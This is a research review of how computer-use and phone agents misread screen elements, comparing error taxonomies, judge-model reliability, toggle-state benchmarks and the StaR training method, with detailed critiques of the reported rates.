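| Failure | Jin and colleagues | *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* | Bu and colleagues | *CUADebug* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks a back arrow that isn't there | Existence | Visual state misunderstanding | Ineffective action, if nothing changes | Visual hallucination |
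| Aims at the right button and hits empty space | Relation | Grounding error | Grounding failure | Coordinate or element grounding error |
| Overlooks a visible target and uses something else | Attribute | Visual state misunderstanding or cognitive failure | Incorrect UI element | Observation omission |
| Misreads which option is selected | Attribute | Visual state misunderstanding | Incorrect parameter | Misrecognition |
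| Reads a button's label but mistakes its function | Attribute | Cognitive failure | Incorrect UI element or lack of knowledge | Semantic misunderstanding |
| Clicks a slider that it has to drag | Attribute | Unclear | Ineffective action, if nothing changes | Interaction mechanics error |

Some classification schemes make fewer distinctions. *OSReward* (2026) counts both inventing elements and missing important cues as perception errors. *MobileWeave* (2026) uses a single category, "visual grounding failure", for agents that fail to locate the correct element or fail to interact with it. It therefore gives the same label to an agent that never finds a slider and one that finds it but clicks it instead of dragging, although the two need different help.

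*GUITAR* maps many runs as a graph of screen states and the actions that connect them, so its evidence doesn't depend on one agent's written reasoning. Failures of interaction knowledge appear in the graph as transitions where different agents repeatedly go wrong, often at filters or mode switches. A shared failure is unlikely to be a random aiming error, but it could still be an aiming problem, since many agents would also miss a very small button.

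Annotators can differ even when they follow the same protocol. Jin and colleagues compared seven vision-language models with the labels of three annotators, each of whom labelled a different part of the data. Six of the seven models matched the exact error type 15 to 28 percentage points less often on one annotator's part than on another's. The annotators may have applied the rules differently, or one part may have contained harder cases.

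*CUADebug* also had a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, build its own classification from failed runs. The model made four attempts, each time starting with no categories and seeing the failures in a different order. No two classifications shared a category name, and each covered only 15% to 28% of the human-made subtypes. Three of the four attempts stopped after about 50 of the 144 cases, which may explain part of the disagreement. The boundaries between error types are therefore largely conventions, and the share of "grounding errors" in two studies can be compared only if both use the same rules for classifying wrong gestures and overlooked targets.

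## How often do agents misread elements?

Jin and colleagues measured how often three small open models from 2025 hallucinate on phone tasks, but published no exact rate for attribute errors. Their overall rates cover all eight error types. With Google's Gemini-3 as the judge, consequential hallucinations appeared in 57.54% of the steps taken by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 54.46% of those by GUI-Owl-7B and 41.27% of those by UI-TARS-1.5-7B. These rates come from queries selected because they tend to cause errors.

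### How HalluClear arrives at its rates

Experts can't label every step of every new agent, so Jin and colleagues use vision-language models to label most steps. They first test these models on steps that experts have labelled.

The expert-labelled set, JQ-Bench (for "judge qualification"), consists largely of steps that agents got wrong, each with up to three acceptable labels. It also includes steps without a consequential hallucination. The researchers describe removing valid actions that differ from the recorded one, but also keeping some on purpose so that a judge can't score well just by comparing the agent's action with the record.

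Seven candidate judges took this test. For each step, a judge sees the query, the screenshot, the recorded action and the agent's output, including its reasoning. It then names one of the eight error types or declares the step free of consequential hallucinations. Its credibility is the share of steps where its answer is one that the experts accept:

C = (steps where the judge's label is in the experts' set) / (all steps in JQ-Bench)

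The final panel of judges was Gemini-3 (credibility 0.814), ByteDance's Seed-1.8 (0.688) and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL (0.600). The credibility measure is lenient on ambiguous steps, because a judge gets full credit for naming any one of three accepted types.

The panel then labels the agents' outputs on a second set, HR-Pool, which gives every agent the same error-prone queries. An agent's hallucination rate is the share of its steps that a judge marks with any of the eight error labels. The last column of the table combines the three judges' rates, giving more weight to judges with higher credibility.

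| Agent, before HalluClear training | Gemini-3 | Seed-1.8 | Qwen3-VL | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.54% | 56.55% | 56.70% | 57.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 54.46% | 39.02% | 41.77% | 45.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.27% | 38.53% | 40.17% | 40.1% |

The three credibilities add up to 2.102. Dividing each by this total gives weights of 0.387, 0.327 and 0.285, so the average for GUI-Owl is:

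0.387 × 54.46 + 0.327 × 39.02 + 0.285 × 41.77 ≈ 45.8

Jin and colleagues apply these weights to the rate for each of the eight error types, not to the overall rate. The result is the same because the overall rate is the sum of those eight rates.

The weighted results are described as "debiased", but a weighted average can't remove a bias that the judges share. Here it barely differs from a plain average, which would be 45.1% for GUI-Owl. The judges' disagreement about GUI-Owl is more important, because how much the model gained from being trained specifically to operate software depends on which judge is right. Gemini-3's scores place it close to Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, while Seed-1.8's place it level with UI-TARS, which had the same kind of training.

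### The attribute errors within the total

The rates for individual error types appear only as bars in a chart, and the attribute bars have no printed values. The vertical axis uses a square-root scale to make rare types visible, so a bar half as tall as another represents a quarter of its rate.

The accompanying text allows a rough upper limit on attribute errors for Qwen2.5-VL. The agent's most common perception errors were relation errors, such as a click that misses its target. Attribute errors therefore made up at most half of the 57.0% total, or 28.5% of steps, and probably much less, since the total also includes six other types. The text doesn't allow a similar estimate for UI-TARS, which made fewer perception errors and more reasoning errors, especially by ignoring instructions.

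Jin and colleagues don't divide attribute errors into appearance, function and interaction affordance. They say appearance errors are relatively infrequent, but they base this on what they saw while labelling, not on a count.

The breakdown by type is also less reliable than the total. Judges report only the first hallucination, which affects which type gets counted but not the overall rate, since one error is enough for that. They are instructed to check perception before reasoning, so a step with a misread icon and a faulty deduction will probably count as a misreading. But if the agent also invented a button, the judge may report that first, and the misread icon isn't counted. The published attribute bars could therefore be too high or too low.

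### How far the judges can be trusted

The judges detect hallucinations more accurately than they classify them. On the binary choice between "hallucination" and "no hallucination", Gemini-3 agrees with the experts on 89.8% of steps, Seed-1.8 on 78.7% and Qwen3-VL on 76.0%. Assessing these rates requires the share of JQ-Bench steps that really are hallucinations. The text doesn't give that share, but it can be calculated from Gemini-3's other scores.

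Call this share h. Gemini-3 finds 94.3% of the hallucinations (its recall), so it misses 0.057h. When it reports a hallucination, it is right 90.9% of the time (its precision), which works out at 0.094h false alarms. Its errors therefore come to 0.151h. Since its accuracy is 89.8%, they must also equal 0.102, so h is about 0.67. The scores of five other candidates imply nearly the same share. (Those of Seed-1.8 don't, probably because of a copying error, since its precision and recall are identical to those of another candidate with a different accuracy.)

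A judge that called every step a hallucination would thus be right about 67% of the time, only nine percentage points below Qwen3-VL. By the same arithmetic, Gemini-3 wrongly flags about a fifth of the valid steps as hallucinations, and Qwen3-VL about 35%.

These false alarms could change the agents' rates considerably. Suppose Gemini-3 makes the same kinds of error on HR-Pool as on JQ-Bench, and let t be the true share of hallucinated steps for UI-TARS:

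0.943t + 0.195(1 − t) = 0.413

This gives a true share t of about 29%, well below the reported 41%. The same calculation for Qwen3-VL, whose labels gave almost the same rate for UI-TARS, gives about 10%. The two results can't both be right, so at least one judge must behave differently on JQ-Bench and HR-Pool. The most likely reason is that valid steps in JQ-Bench are unusually hard to recognize, because some differ from the recorded action. Correct steps that match the record should cause fewer false alarms. If Gemini-3 raised no false alarms on HR-Pool, the true share would be 44%. A range of roughly 29% to 44% is therefore a fairer summary of Gemini-3's labels for UI-TARS than 41.27%.

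Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a judge can do well on JQ-Bench and still misjudge a particular agent's outputs. They try to limit this by drawing similar queries for both sets and by using general-purpose models as judges instead of training one on their own labels.

The labels in JQ-Bench are another concern. The researchers did the labelling themselves, because they thought it required a good understanding of how agents behave, and they revised some labels after seeing the judges' answers. When several judges repeatedly failed on a step, the annotators read the judges' reasoning and discussed whether the proposed type was reasonable. If all the annotators agreed that it was, they added it to the accepted labels, or considered replacing one if the step already had three.

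They argue that this was a conservative way to improve the labels and did not leak the judges' answers into the test, because a change required unanimous agreement. They also cite newer models scoring higher than older ones as evidence of clear rules and careful labelling.

The defence is only partly convincing. Rechecking a label makes sense when several capable models' answers differ from it, and some of the original labels were probably wrong. But the procedure starts from judges' answers that were marked wrong, so corrections will mostly raise the judges' scores, and it would miss wrong labels that the judges agreed with. Newer models would also tend to score higher if the labels had shifted towards their answers. A second set, labelled by outsiders who had not seen any judge's output, would provide better evidence.

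The revisions affect the overall rates less, because those rates depend on these labels only through the choice and weighting of judges. Gemini-3's rates are the ones to use if only one set is quoted, partly because Gemini-3, unlike the other six candidates, named an accepted type about equally often on different annotators' parts of JQ-Bench (80.6% on the first and 82.5% on the third).

### Why these are not everyday rates

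HR-Pool is meant to be hard. Its weighted hallucination rates are 57% for Qwen2.5-VL, 46% for GUI-Owl and 40% for UI-TARS. On the ordinary test steps of AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey, the same models failed 44%, 40% and 35% of steps for any reason, averaged over versions with and without step-by-step instructions. Their hallucination rates on those steps must be lower still, because some of the failures are valid actions that merely differ from the recorded ones.

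Accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of screen. On ScreenSpot-V2, a grounding test with phone, desktop and web screens, the three agents found the right element in 77% to 87% of cases. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses crowded screens from professional software, they found it in 23% to 44%. A rate measured on phone apps is therefore a poor guide to how the same agent would do in a photo editor on a large monitor.

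### GPT-5.4-mini over whole tasks

*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* counts failures per task instead of per step. The agent was GPT-5.4-mini, the small version of an OpenAI model from 2026. It attempted 316 tasks from OSWorld, a widely used collection of desktop tasks on Linux, and 50 browser tasks from WebForge, with at most 50 steps per task. A judge built on OpenAI's Codex then read the records of tasks that failed or only partly succeeded, and listed every type of failure it found.

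On OSWorld, the judge found that the agent misread what was on the screen (visual state misunderstanding) in 73.1% of tasks and failed to find an operation that wasn't yet visible (hidden operation blindness) in 67.1%. Cognitive failures, such as a wrong plan, affected 82.6% of tasks, and grounding errors affected 27.5%.

These are shares of all tasks, including the successful ones, so 73.1% corresponds to 231 of the 316. One task can have several labels, and the four percentages add up to 250%. At least 40% of tasks must have had both a misread screen and a hidden operation that the agent didn't find. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that better vision alone would rescue 73% of tasks. (The agent's success rate was 18.3%, which together with the 82.6% for cognitive failures comes to slightly more than 100%. The success rate may include credit for partly completed tasks, which the judge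 also labels as failures.)

On WebForge, by contrast, grounding errors affected 70.0% of tasks and hidden operation blindness only 8.0%. The researchers' explanation is that web pages have many small targets but usually show their controls, while desktop programs put many commands in menus. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying target size. The sample was also small, with only 50 tasks, and the agent completed just one of them.

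A third test, AgentNetBench, scores single actions on stored screenshots. The judge found visual state misunderstanding in 45.1% of the agent's actions. This figure measures something different from the OSWorld figure. If an agent independently misread the screen in 45.1% of its steps, 95% of its five-step tasks would contain at least one misreading. In a live task, the agent can recover from a misreading or succeed despite it, and the judge labels only errors that help explain a failure. On stored screenshots, each wrong action counts on its own.

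None of these percentages measures how often agents make attribute errors. Visual state misunderstanding also covers misreadings of the whole screen and leaves out wrong gestures on controls that the agent read correctly. The study also reports no check of its judge against human labels.

### What people found in failed desktop runs

In two other studies, people sorted the errors. For GUI-RobustEval, Bu and colleagues had experts find the step where each failed OSWorld run first went wrong and choose the types of error that applied. The runs came from 12 agents, most of them models from 2025 such as OpenAI's o3, UI-TARS and OpenCUA. The last column shows how often, on average, five leading agents still completed the task when they took over after the error.

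| Type of error | Labels | Share of all labels | Later success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding failure | 105 | 20% | 35.2% |
| Ineffective action | 68 | 13% | 42.6% |
| Missed a necessary step | 67 | 13% | 28.6% |
| Incorrect UI element | 64 | 12% | 43.1% |
| Incorrect tool usage | 50 | 10% | 23.1% |
| Wrong target, such as a file or cell range | 40 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Incorrect parameter | 36 | 7% | 22.8% |
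| Lack of knowledge | 31 | 6% | 22.9% |
| Misunderstood the task | 23 | 4% | 16.7% |
| Typing error | 21 | 4% | 45.4% |
| Failed to stop | 13 | 3% | 11.1% |

Imprecise execution was a more common label than choosing the wrong element, by 105 to 64. Attribute errors don't have their own row. Many would fall under "incorrect UI element", "ineffective action" or "lack of knowledge". These three rows make up 31% of all labels, but they also include other errors. For example, an ineffective action may be a repeated click on the correct button.

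The percentages are shares of 518 labels, not of 518 runs, because one mistake can have several labels. They come from a benchmark that includes only runs the researchers could replay reliably. If some kinds of error are harder to replay, the counts will understate them.

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger agent, GPT-5.4, on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs. Working from screenshots alone, the agent fully completed 59.1% of the tasks. The researchers randomly sampled 80 of its failed runs and assigned each a single main cause. In 49 runs (61.3%), the agent failed to carry out the workflow, for instance by doing things in the wrong order, skipping a confirmation or stopping too early. In the other 31 (38.7%), it failed to find or reach the right control among the menus, tabs and dialogs.

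Zhou and colleagues call these shares coarse because an agent may miss a menu when it doesn't know the workflow, or abandon the workflow when it can't find the menu. With 80 runs, chance alone could move the 38.7% by about ten points either way. Failures caused by misread controls could be in either group. An agent that doesn't recognize a settings icon has a problem finding controls, while one that doesn't realize a dialog needs a click on "Apply" has a workflow problem.

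A follow-up experiment tested how much of this came from not knowing the procedure. For 176 of the tasks, the researchers rewrote the instructions to include the menu paths, the names of controls and the order of steps. In an audio editor, for example, the new instructions said to click the small arrow beside a track's name and choose "Name...". The average time per task fell by about a fifth, from 397 to 315 seconds, but the success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one more task. GPT-5.4 had evidently wasted time looking for controls, but not knowing the procedure was rarely why it failed these tasks. It still had to recognize each control on the screen, operate it accurately and keep track of the result.

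### Scores of newer models

Newer models finish far more tasks than the agents in these studies. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results for a revised version of OSWorld, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on August 1, 2026. The model worked without an accessibility tree or a separate channel for running code. The best system of any kind reached 90.2% by August 7.

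Part of such a score has little to do with reading controls. The research group Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks in *OSWorld* can be solved in a terminal alone, and that another 30% can rely heavily on Python scripts. Even an agent limited to mouse and keyboard can open a terminal window and type commands, so it can avoid many buttons and sliders. Epoch AI also found serious errors, such as wrong answer keys, in about 10% of tasks. The tasks have changed over time, but if a similar share is still faulty, these errors may explain a good part of the 14% that Claude Fable 5 failed. Most tasks are also short. According to Epoch AI, a high score means that a model can do simple, realistic tasks in popular open-source programs on Linux.

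A successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), is much harder. Its tasks take an agent more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original, and most involve moving information between programs. According to Epoch AI, there are 108 tasks, each with many checkpoints, and they take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Snorkel AI, which supported the project, reports that the best system in the *OSWorld 2.0* paper completed 20.6% of the tasks in full. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* page identifies that system as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. By September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 41.7%, according to AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026).

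The longer tasks alone could account for the fall from 86.0% to 41.7%, so it doesn't mean that the newer model reads screens less well. As a rough measure, if every step carries the same independent chance of an error that ruins the task, a 41.7% success rate over 250 steps implies a chance of about 0.35% per step, or one such error in nearly 290 steps. An 86.0% success rate over 30 steps implies about 0.5% per step, and more if the tasks were shorter.

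Under the same assumption, Claude Fable 5.1 misreads an element in a way that ruins the task in at most about 0.35% of its steps on OSWorld 2.0, even if such misreadings cause every failure. That is far below the rates for the small 2025 agents on HR-Pool, although those rates also include errors an agent could have recovered from. A success rate doesn't measure how often Claude Fable 5.1 misreads a control, notices the mistake and corrects it.

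## Can agents tell what a control looks like and whether it is on or off?

An agent told to turn Bluetooth on should click the switch if it is off and leave it alone if it is already on. Its action therefore shows whether it took the switch's state into account. In *See, Think, Act*, Wu and colleagues built a test for phone agents from such instructions.

### How 40,918 switches became a test

The screenshots come from six public datasets, though one, Android in the Wild, supplies more than 90% of the examples. A program called OmniParser marked elements that looked clickable. Two vision-language models, Qwen-2-VL-72B and GLM-4V, then independently judged whether each element was a toggle (a switch, checkbox or other control with two lasting states), whether it was on or off, and what it controlled. The researchers kept only the 40,918 toggles on which both models agreed.

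Each toggle produced two instructions. If a notifications switch was on, the agent should click it when told to "turn off notifications" and declare the task completed without touching anything when told to "turn on notifications". Of the 81,836 examples, 73,652 were for training and 8,184 for testing. Half the examples in each set needed a click, so an agent that ignores the screen and always clicks chooses the right type of action half the time.

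The metrics score an agent's decision to click separately from where it clicks. The results for OS-Atlas-7B, a small open agent from 2024, show why this matters.

| What OS-Atlas-7B did | Switch needed a click | Switch was already right |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked anywhere | 98.51% | 64.10% |
| Clicked the switch itself | 52.10% | 28.67% |
| Declared the task completed | 1.27% | 35.80% |

The agent reversed a correct setting in 28.67% (about 1,170) of the 4,092 cases where it should have done nothing. It made the opposite mistake, stopping when the switch needed a click, only 1.27% of the time.

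More than half of its unnecessary clicks missed the switch, so it reversed fewer settings than it would have with better aim. GPT-5 missed even more often. It clicked in 36.14% of the cases where the switch was already set correctly, but hit the switch in only 3.01%. When a click was needed, GPT-5 hit the switch just 15.30% of the time, perhaps partly because its prompt was written for another agent, UI-TARS. Its low rate of reversed settings therefore doesn't show that it read the switches well, since a model with the same judgement and better aim would reverse many more.

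### Misreading or a habit of clicking?

An agent may click a switch that is already on because it sees the switch as off, or because it clicks whenever an instruction mentions a switch. Wu and colleagues ran several versions of the test that help separate these causes. In one, the prompt included the switch's current state. In another, the agent was instructed to read the current state itself, work out the wanted state and compare the two. The table shows the share of already-correct switches that each agent clicked anyway.

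| Agent | No help | Given the current state | Told to compare states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 64.10% | 61.73% | 49.62% | 46.60% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 48.29% | 42.67% | 27.54% | 26.56% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 40.37% | 26.78% | 17.77% | 14.81% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 39.15% | 28.18% | 23.68% | 40.57% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 30.69% | 29.99% | 30.28% | 30.40% |
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 20.67% | 7.70% | 19.67% | 10.26% |

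Telling OS-Atlas the state of the switch removed hardly any of its unnecessary clicks, which suggests that misreading was not their main cause. UI-TARS gained much more from the instruction to compare, which raised the share of already-correct switches it handled properly from 39.96% to 71.38%. The instruction added no information about the switch, so UI-TARS must have been able to read many of the switches it had been clicking.

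Qwen-2-VL-72B, the largest open model in the test, shows the reverse pattern. Being told to compare made little difference, while being given the state cut its unnecessary clicks by more than half. Misreading probably explains more of its errors. (GUI-Owl did worse with both kinds of help than with either alone, which suggests that small agents can react unpredictably to longer prompts.)

A simple model gives a rough idea of the size of the habit. Suppose an agent clicks without regard to the state in a share h of cases. In the rest, it reads the switch correctly with probability r and acts on what it read. Then:

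Clicks when needed = h + (1 − h)r

Clicks when not needed = h + (1 − h)(1 − r)

The two rates add up to 1 + h. For OS-Atlas they are 0.985 and 0.641, so h is about 0.63 and r about 0.96. The model predicts that an agent given the true state (r = 1) would still click 63% of already-correct switches, and OS-Atlas clicked 61.73%. For UI-TARS it predicts 43%, and the observed rate was 42.67%. The fit is worse for Qwen-2-VL-72B, with 17% predicted and 7.70% observed. Giving Qwen-2-VL-72B the state may have reduced its automatic clicking as well as corrected its misreadings.

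The two small agents' errors seem to come far more from a tendency to click than from misreading whether a control is on or off. Wu and colleagues suggest that prompting does little to teach an agent that some instructions require no action. This makes sense if, in the recorded tasks used for training, "turn on Wi-Fi" is nearly always followed by a click.

Results from *EvoGUI* (2026) also suggest a click habit. Models were shown two successive web pages and had to identify the action that led from one to the other. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a later version of UI-TARS, recognized 96.3% of the clicks but only 16.7% of the typing and 1.3% of the selections from a list. Qwen3.5-27B lost only about a quarter of its accuracy on this task when the researchers withheld the images, so a model can evidently score fairly well by knowing that most actions are clicks.

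Still, it is hard to tell misreading from habit in a single case. In one run, OS-Atlas had to turn on Wi-Fi that was already on. It treated the switch as off, clicked it, and kept turning Wi-Fi off and on in a loop. The agent may have misread the image. But "turn on Wi-Fi" also suggests that Wi-Fi is off, and an agent that relies on the wording could describe the switch as off without closely checking the image.

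### Training agents to check before clicking

Wu and colleagues' remedy is state-aware reasoning, or StaR. Before acting, the agent writes out the current state it sees in the screenshot, the state the user wants, and a decision to click only if the two differ. They trained four agents on the 73,652 training examples with this reasoning added, and mixed in ordinary phone tasks so that the agents would keep their other skills.

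| Agent | Correct actions, before → after | Already-correct switches clicked, before → after | Needed clicks that hit the switch, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 43.95% → 79.72% | 64.10% → 3.52% | 52.10% → 62.95% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 47.45% → 77.86% | 48.29% → 3.45% | 54.94% → 59.19% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 64.08% → 79.00% | 30.69% → 2.54% | 60.04% → 60.53% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 53.57% → 77.60% | 39.15% → 3.67% | 48.97% → 58.87% |

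After training, the agents made almost no unnecessary clicks, but they stopped too early in a few more cases (from 1.27% to 4.23% for OS-Atlas). Their aim improved much less. They still missed about four in ten of the switches they needed to click, and these misses now account for most of their errors.

The written comparison may not be the main reason for the improvement. When the researchers trained OS-Atlas without the first step, reading the current state, it clicked 16.01% of already-correct switches. That is worse than the 3.52% it reached with the step included, but it is still about four-fifths of the full drop from 64.10%. Tens of thousands of training examples in which the right answer was to do nothing probably account for much of the improvement, which again suggests that the mistaken clicks come from habit.

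There is also a problem with the labels. Wu and colleagues checked 200 examples by hand and found that 91% of the state labels were correct. They had estimated a higher figure from the accuracy of the two labelling models, p₁ = 0.81 and p₂ = 0.80. If the models err independently, the share of correct labels among those they agree on is:

p = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)) ≈ 0.945

But two vision-language models may well make the same mistakes. If both label a pale switch as "on", their labels match and the error stays in the test. The difference between 94.5% and 91% could also be due to chance in a sample of 200.

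An agent that read every switch correctly would match only about 91% of the labels, because the rest are wrong. The trained agents matched between 96.33% and 97.46% on switches already in the correct state. OS-Atlas must have reproduced at least about 60% of the wrong labels to score 96.48%. Sampling error could explain part of the gap between 91% and these scores, but probably not all of it. The agents therefore seem to have learned some of the labellers' mistakes while learning to read switches, and the training would make them consistently wrong on those switches. The comparison also favours Qwen-2-VL-72B, the best untrained agent, because it was one of the two labellers.

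The wrong labels have less effect on the results before training. If OS-Atlas clicked nearly all of the 9% of switches that were wrongly labelled as already correct, its click rate on the rest would be about 61% instead of 64.10%.

A live test on an emulated Android phone doesn't rely on the labels, because agents are scored on whether they complete each of 20 tasks, such as turning on captions in YouTube. Completing one part of a two-part task earns half a point. With StaR training, OS-Atlas went from 2 to 11 and AgentCPM-GUI from 4 to 8.5. UI-TARS went from 7 to 8, which could easily be luck. The results are encouraging for switches in general, but only four of the tasks start with the switch already in the wanted state, so the test provides little evidence about whether the agents stopped reversing correct settings.

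### Colours, icons and disabled controls

In GUI Knowledge Bench, Shi and colleagues ask models about the state of screen elements without requiring any action. A box or dot marks the relevant part of the screenshot, so the model doesn't have to find it. The questions include whether a button is enabled, a paragraph is selected or a switch is on. OpenAI's o3 answered 83.03% correctly, Gemini-2.5-Pro 81.19% and GPT-5-Chat 78.90%. Among the small open models, GUI-Owl-7B scored 60.09%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 53.21% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B 49.54%.

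UI-TARS-1.5-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to operate software. Shi and colleagues suggest that this training made it worse at following the format of structured questions. But the percentages are consistent with a set of 218 questions, in which case the two models differ by only eight answers. A safer conclusion is that the training did not noticeably improve the model's reading of control states.

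Some of these errors have little to do with how clearly a model sees the screen. One question shows Safari with a "What's New" panel in front of a grid of icons and asks whether the panel blocks the icons. It doesn't, but GPT-5-Chat and Gemini-2.5-Pro both answered that it does. Gemini's explanation was that, by standard design, everything behind such a window is disabled. It detected the panel but applied a convention that did not hold in this case.

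Shi and colleagues also turned 39 of their questions into tasks to test whether this knowledge matters in practice. For example, a question about whether search results are restricted to Japan became an instruction to restrict them, which takes one click on a switch. Models that got the question wrong always failed the task, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is necessary for success. But models that got the question right also failed in 80% to 100% of cases. Gemini-2.5-Pro failed every task, whether or not it had answered the question correctly, so its results are not evidence that the knowledge made a difference. The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is too small and its tasks too hard to establish it.

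*Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) reports that a newer open model, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, scored 75.45% on the benchmark overall, compared with 73.30% for o3. The paper highlights the model's scores on functions and the details of actions, but does not mention state among its strengths.

Many programs show a state only through colour or position. *MatToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on materials science software, includes several examples. VESTA, a program for drawing crystal structures, marks the current drawing style with a coloured radio button and the chosen polyhedron style with a highlighted icon. DigitalMicrograph, used for electron microscopy, shows green corner handles when a shape is complete. Text recognition can't detect these states, so the benchmark's scoring programs have to examine the pixels. An agent also has to identify the icon, and *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through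 Logit Sharpness* (2025) finds that models are poor at locating rare or unfamiliar icons.

Other cases require an agent to combine cues. *MPR-GUI* (2025) includes instructions for writing questions about, for example, a lock icon next to a greyed-out button, where the answer depends on both the icon's meaning and the button's colour. Setting a control to an exact state is harder, because the agent must also act in the right place. On Ji and colleagues' FineState-Bench, the best success rate was 32.8% on web pages and 22.8% averaged across platforms.

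### Noticing what changed between two screens

An agent can read a screenshot correctly and still be wrong about a switch if the screenshot is out of date. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traces 88 of 335 failures to software tools giving an agent information that did not match the live interface. Some tools kept describing a page after a dialog had covered it, and others treated a task as complete without evidence of the resulting state.

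To catch such problems, an agent has to compare screens over time. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, test this with recordings of people doing office work on Linux. They divide the computer's state s_t into five parts:

s_t = (v_t, h_t, p_t, r_t, c_t)

Here v_t is what the screen shows, h_t is hidden application state such as keyboard focus or the clipboard, p_t is the saved files, r_t is the running processes and c_t is the task context. A saved document and an unsaved one may differ on screen by a single character in the title bar.

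In the first of two tests, a model puts three shuffled screenshots from one recording in order. In 105 of the 463 sets, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model has to notice this without being warned. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best on the ordinary sets, ordering 65.1% of them correctly, followed by GPT-5.6-Sol at 64.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 57.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 was more reliable at telling which screenshots belonged together than at ordering them. In the sets with a foreign screenshot, it identified that screenshot up to 97.1% of the time, but under the same settings it got the whole answer right in only 51.4% of them.

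About a quarter of the sets involve hidden state, such as whether a document has been saved or whether notifications are really off. The models did about as well on these as on the rest. All eight scored 0.5 to 9 percentage points higher when they also received the task instruction, presumably because it indicated which small change to look for. The leading models did worst on sets where the plan changed partway through, for example because of a late cancellation. None of the models got more than 47.7% of these right.

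In the second test, a model sees the screen immediately before and after one action and has to name the action. The best F1 score for clicks was 0.96. F1 combines the share of real clicks a model finds with the share of its "click" answers that are correct, and 1 is perfect. But always answering "click" would already score 0.83, because 70.8% of the actions are clicks. For key commands the best F1 score was 0.66, and no model named the exact keys more than 46.4% of the time.

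Two screenshots often don't contain enough information to identify the action that happened between them. Pillai and colleagues started with 2,732 pairs of screens, and their reviewers discarded 43% of them, many because the action was ambiguous or more than one action could have produced the same change. A working agent has an easier job in one respect, because it knows the order of its own screenshots and which action it just took. To check a switch, it only has to see whether the expected change happened, so Gemini 3.6 Flash's score of 65.1% for ordering shuffled screens does not mean that it would misjudge a third of its own clicks.

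## Do agents understand what a control does?

An agent can read a control's text, colour and state correctly and still be wrong about what a click will do. The screen rarely states what a control does, so the agent has to infer this from the label, the icon, the position and the conventions of other software.

### Four cues and how they mislead

*UIAnchor* (2026), a system for operating phones, infers what each icon does in explicit steps. It first finds the text nearest to the icon by measuring the gap between the edges of their bounding boxes. If the text is informative, such as "Favorites" or "Share", the system uses it as the icon's function. If not, a small vision model predicts the function from a picture of the icon and its surroundings. The first step could go wrong in a tightly packed toolbar, where the nearest text may belong to a neighboring icon.

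Even a control's label can mislead an agent. *HATS* (2026), a method for producing training examples, describes a "Save" button that behaves differently when the user is editing an item than when creating one. Agents also match words while missing their meaning. *UI-Vision* (Nayak, Jian and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering 83 desktop programs, describes a small agent, OS-Atlas-7B, that was asked to find a whole region of the screen but picked a single item labelled "Design", a word that was also in the request.

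Icons are even more ambiguous. A "+" may create a folder in one place and add a contact in another. *SecAgent* (2026) lists the possible functions of common phone icons. A chain link, for example, can mean connecting something, copying a link or inserting a hyperlink. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AUITestAgent*, found that their app-testing agent sometimes mispredicted what icons without text did. They thought the underlying model knew too little about mobile app design, particularly in Chinese apps, so they compiled a library of difficult icons and their functions by hand.

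Nearby elements can help an agent work out what a control does. An unfamiliar icon in a row of text-formatting buttons, for instance, probably formats text. *AutoGUI-v2* (2026), a test of functional understanding on six operating systems, counts how many other elements lie close to each target. The open model Qwen3-VL-32B found 79.2% of the targets with the most neighbours, but only 64.9% of those with the fewest. However, Nayak and colleagues found that the accuracy of UI-TARS-72B dropped sharply as the number of elements in the whole screenshot rose, perhaps because crowded screens also have smaller elements.

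Agents make mistakes when they apply one system's conventions to another. Asked to minimize a window on an Apple system, UI-TARS pointed to where the minimize button is in Windows. Presumably, it had learned what minimizing means but had learned the wrong button location for this screen.

### Asking for a control by its function

Several benchmarks test functional understanding by describing what an element does and asking the model to point to it. An early one, FuncPred, comes from *AutoGUI* (2025). According to *GoClick* (2026), FuncPred is hard because its descriptions don't mention how the element looks or where it is.

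To find out whether function makes the task harder, a benchmark also needs plain descriptions for comparison. Three benchmarks have them:

- UI-Vision asks for 1,772 elements by name and again by function. "Save Button", for example, becomes "Save the current document or data". GPT-4o wrote the functional versions and human reviewers checked them.
- AutoGUI-v2 asks for the same elements by function, by appearance and by intent (what the user wants to do). There are 1,076 functional requests, and the targets come from groups of elements that look alike but do different things.
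- VenusBench-GD has 700 functional requests, such as one to enable the device's GPS. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VenusBench-GD*, compare them with requests that give an element's type or text, but these are for different elements.

Two open grounding models from 2025 have results on all three. The UI-Vision figures come from *GUI-Spotlight* (2025), which reprints them for comparison.

| Benchmark | Plain description | UI-Venus-Ground-7B, plain → function | UI-Venus-Ground-72B, plain → function |
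|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Vision | Name | 36.1% → 32.8% | 45.6% → 42.3% |
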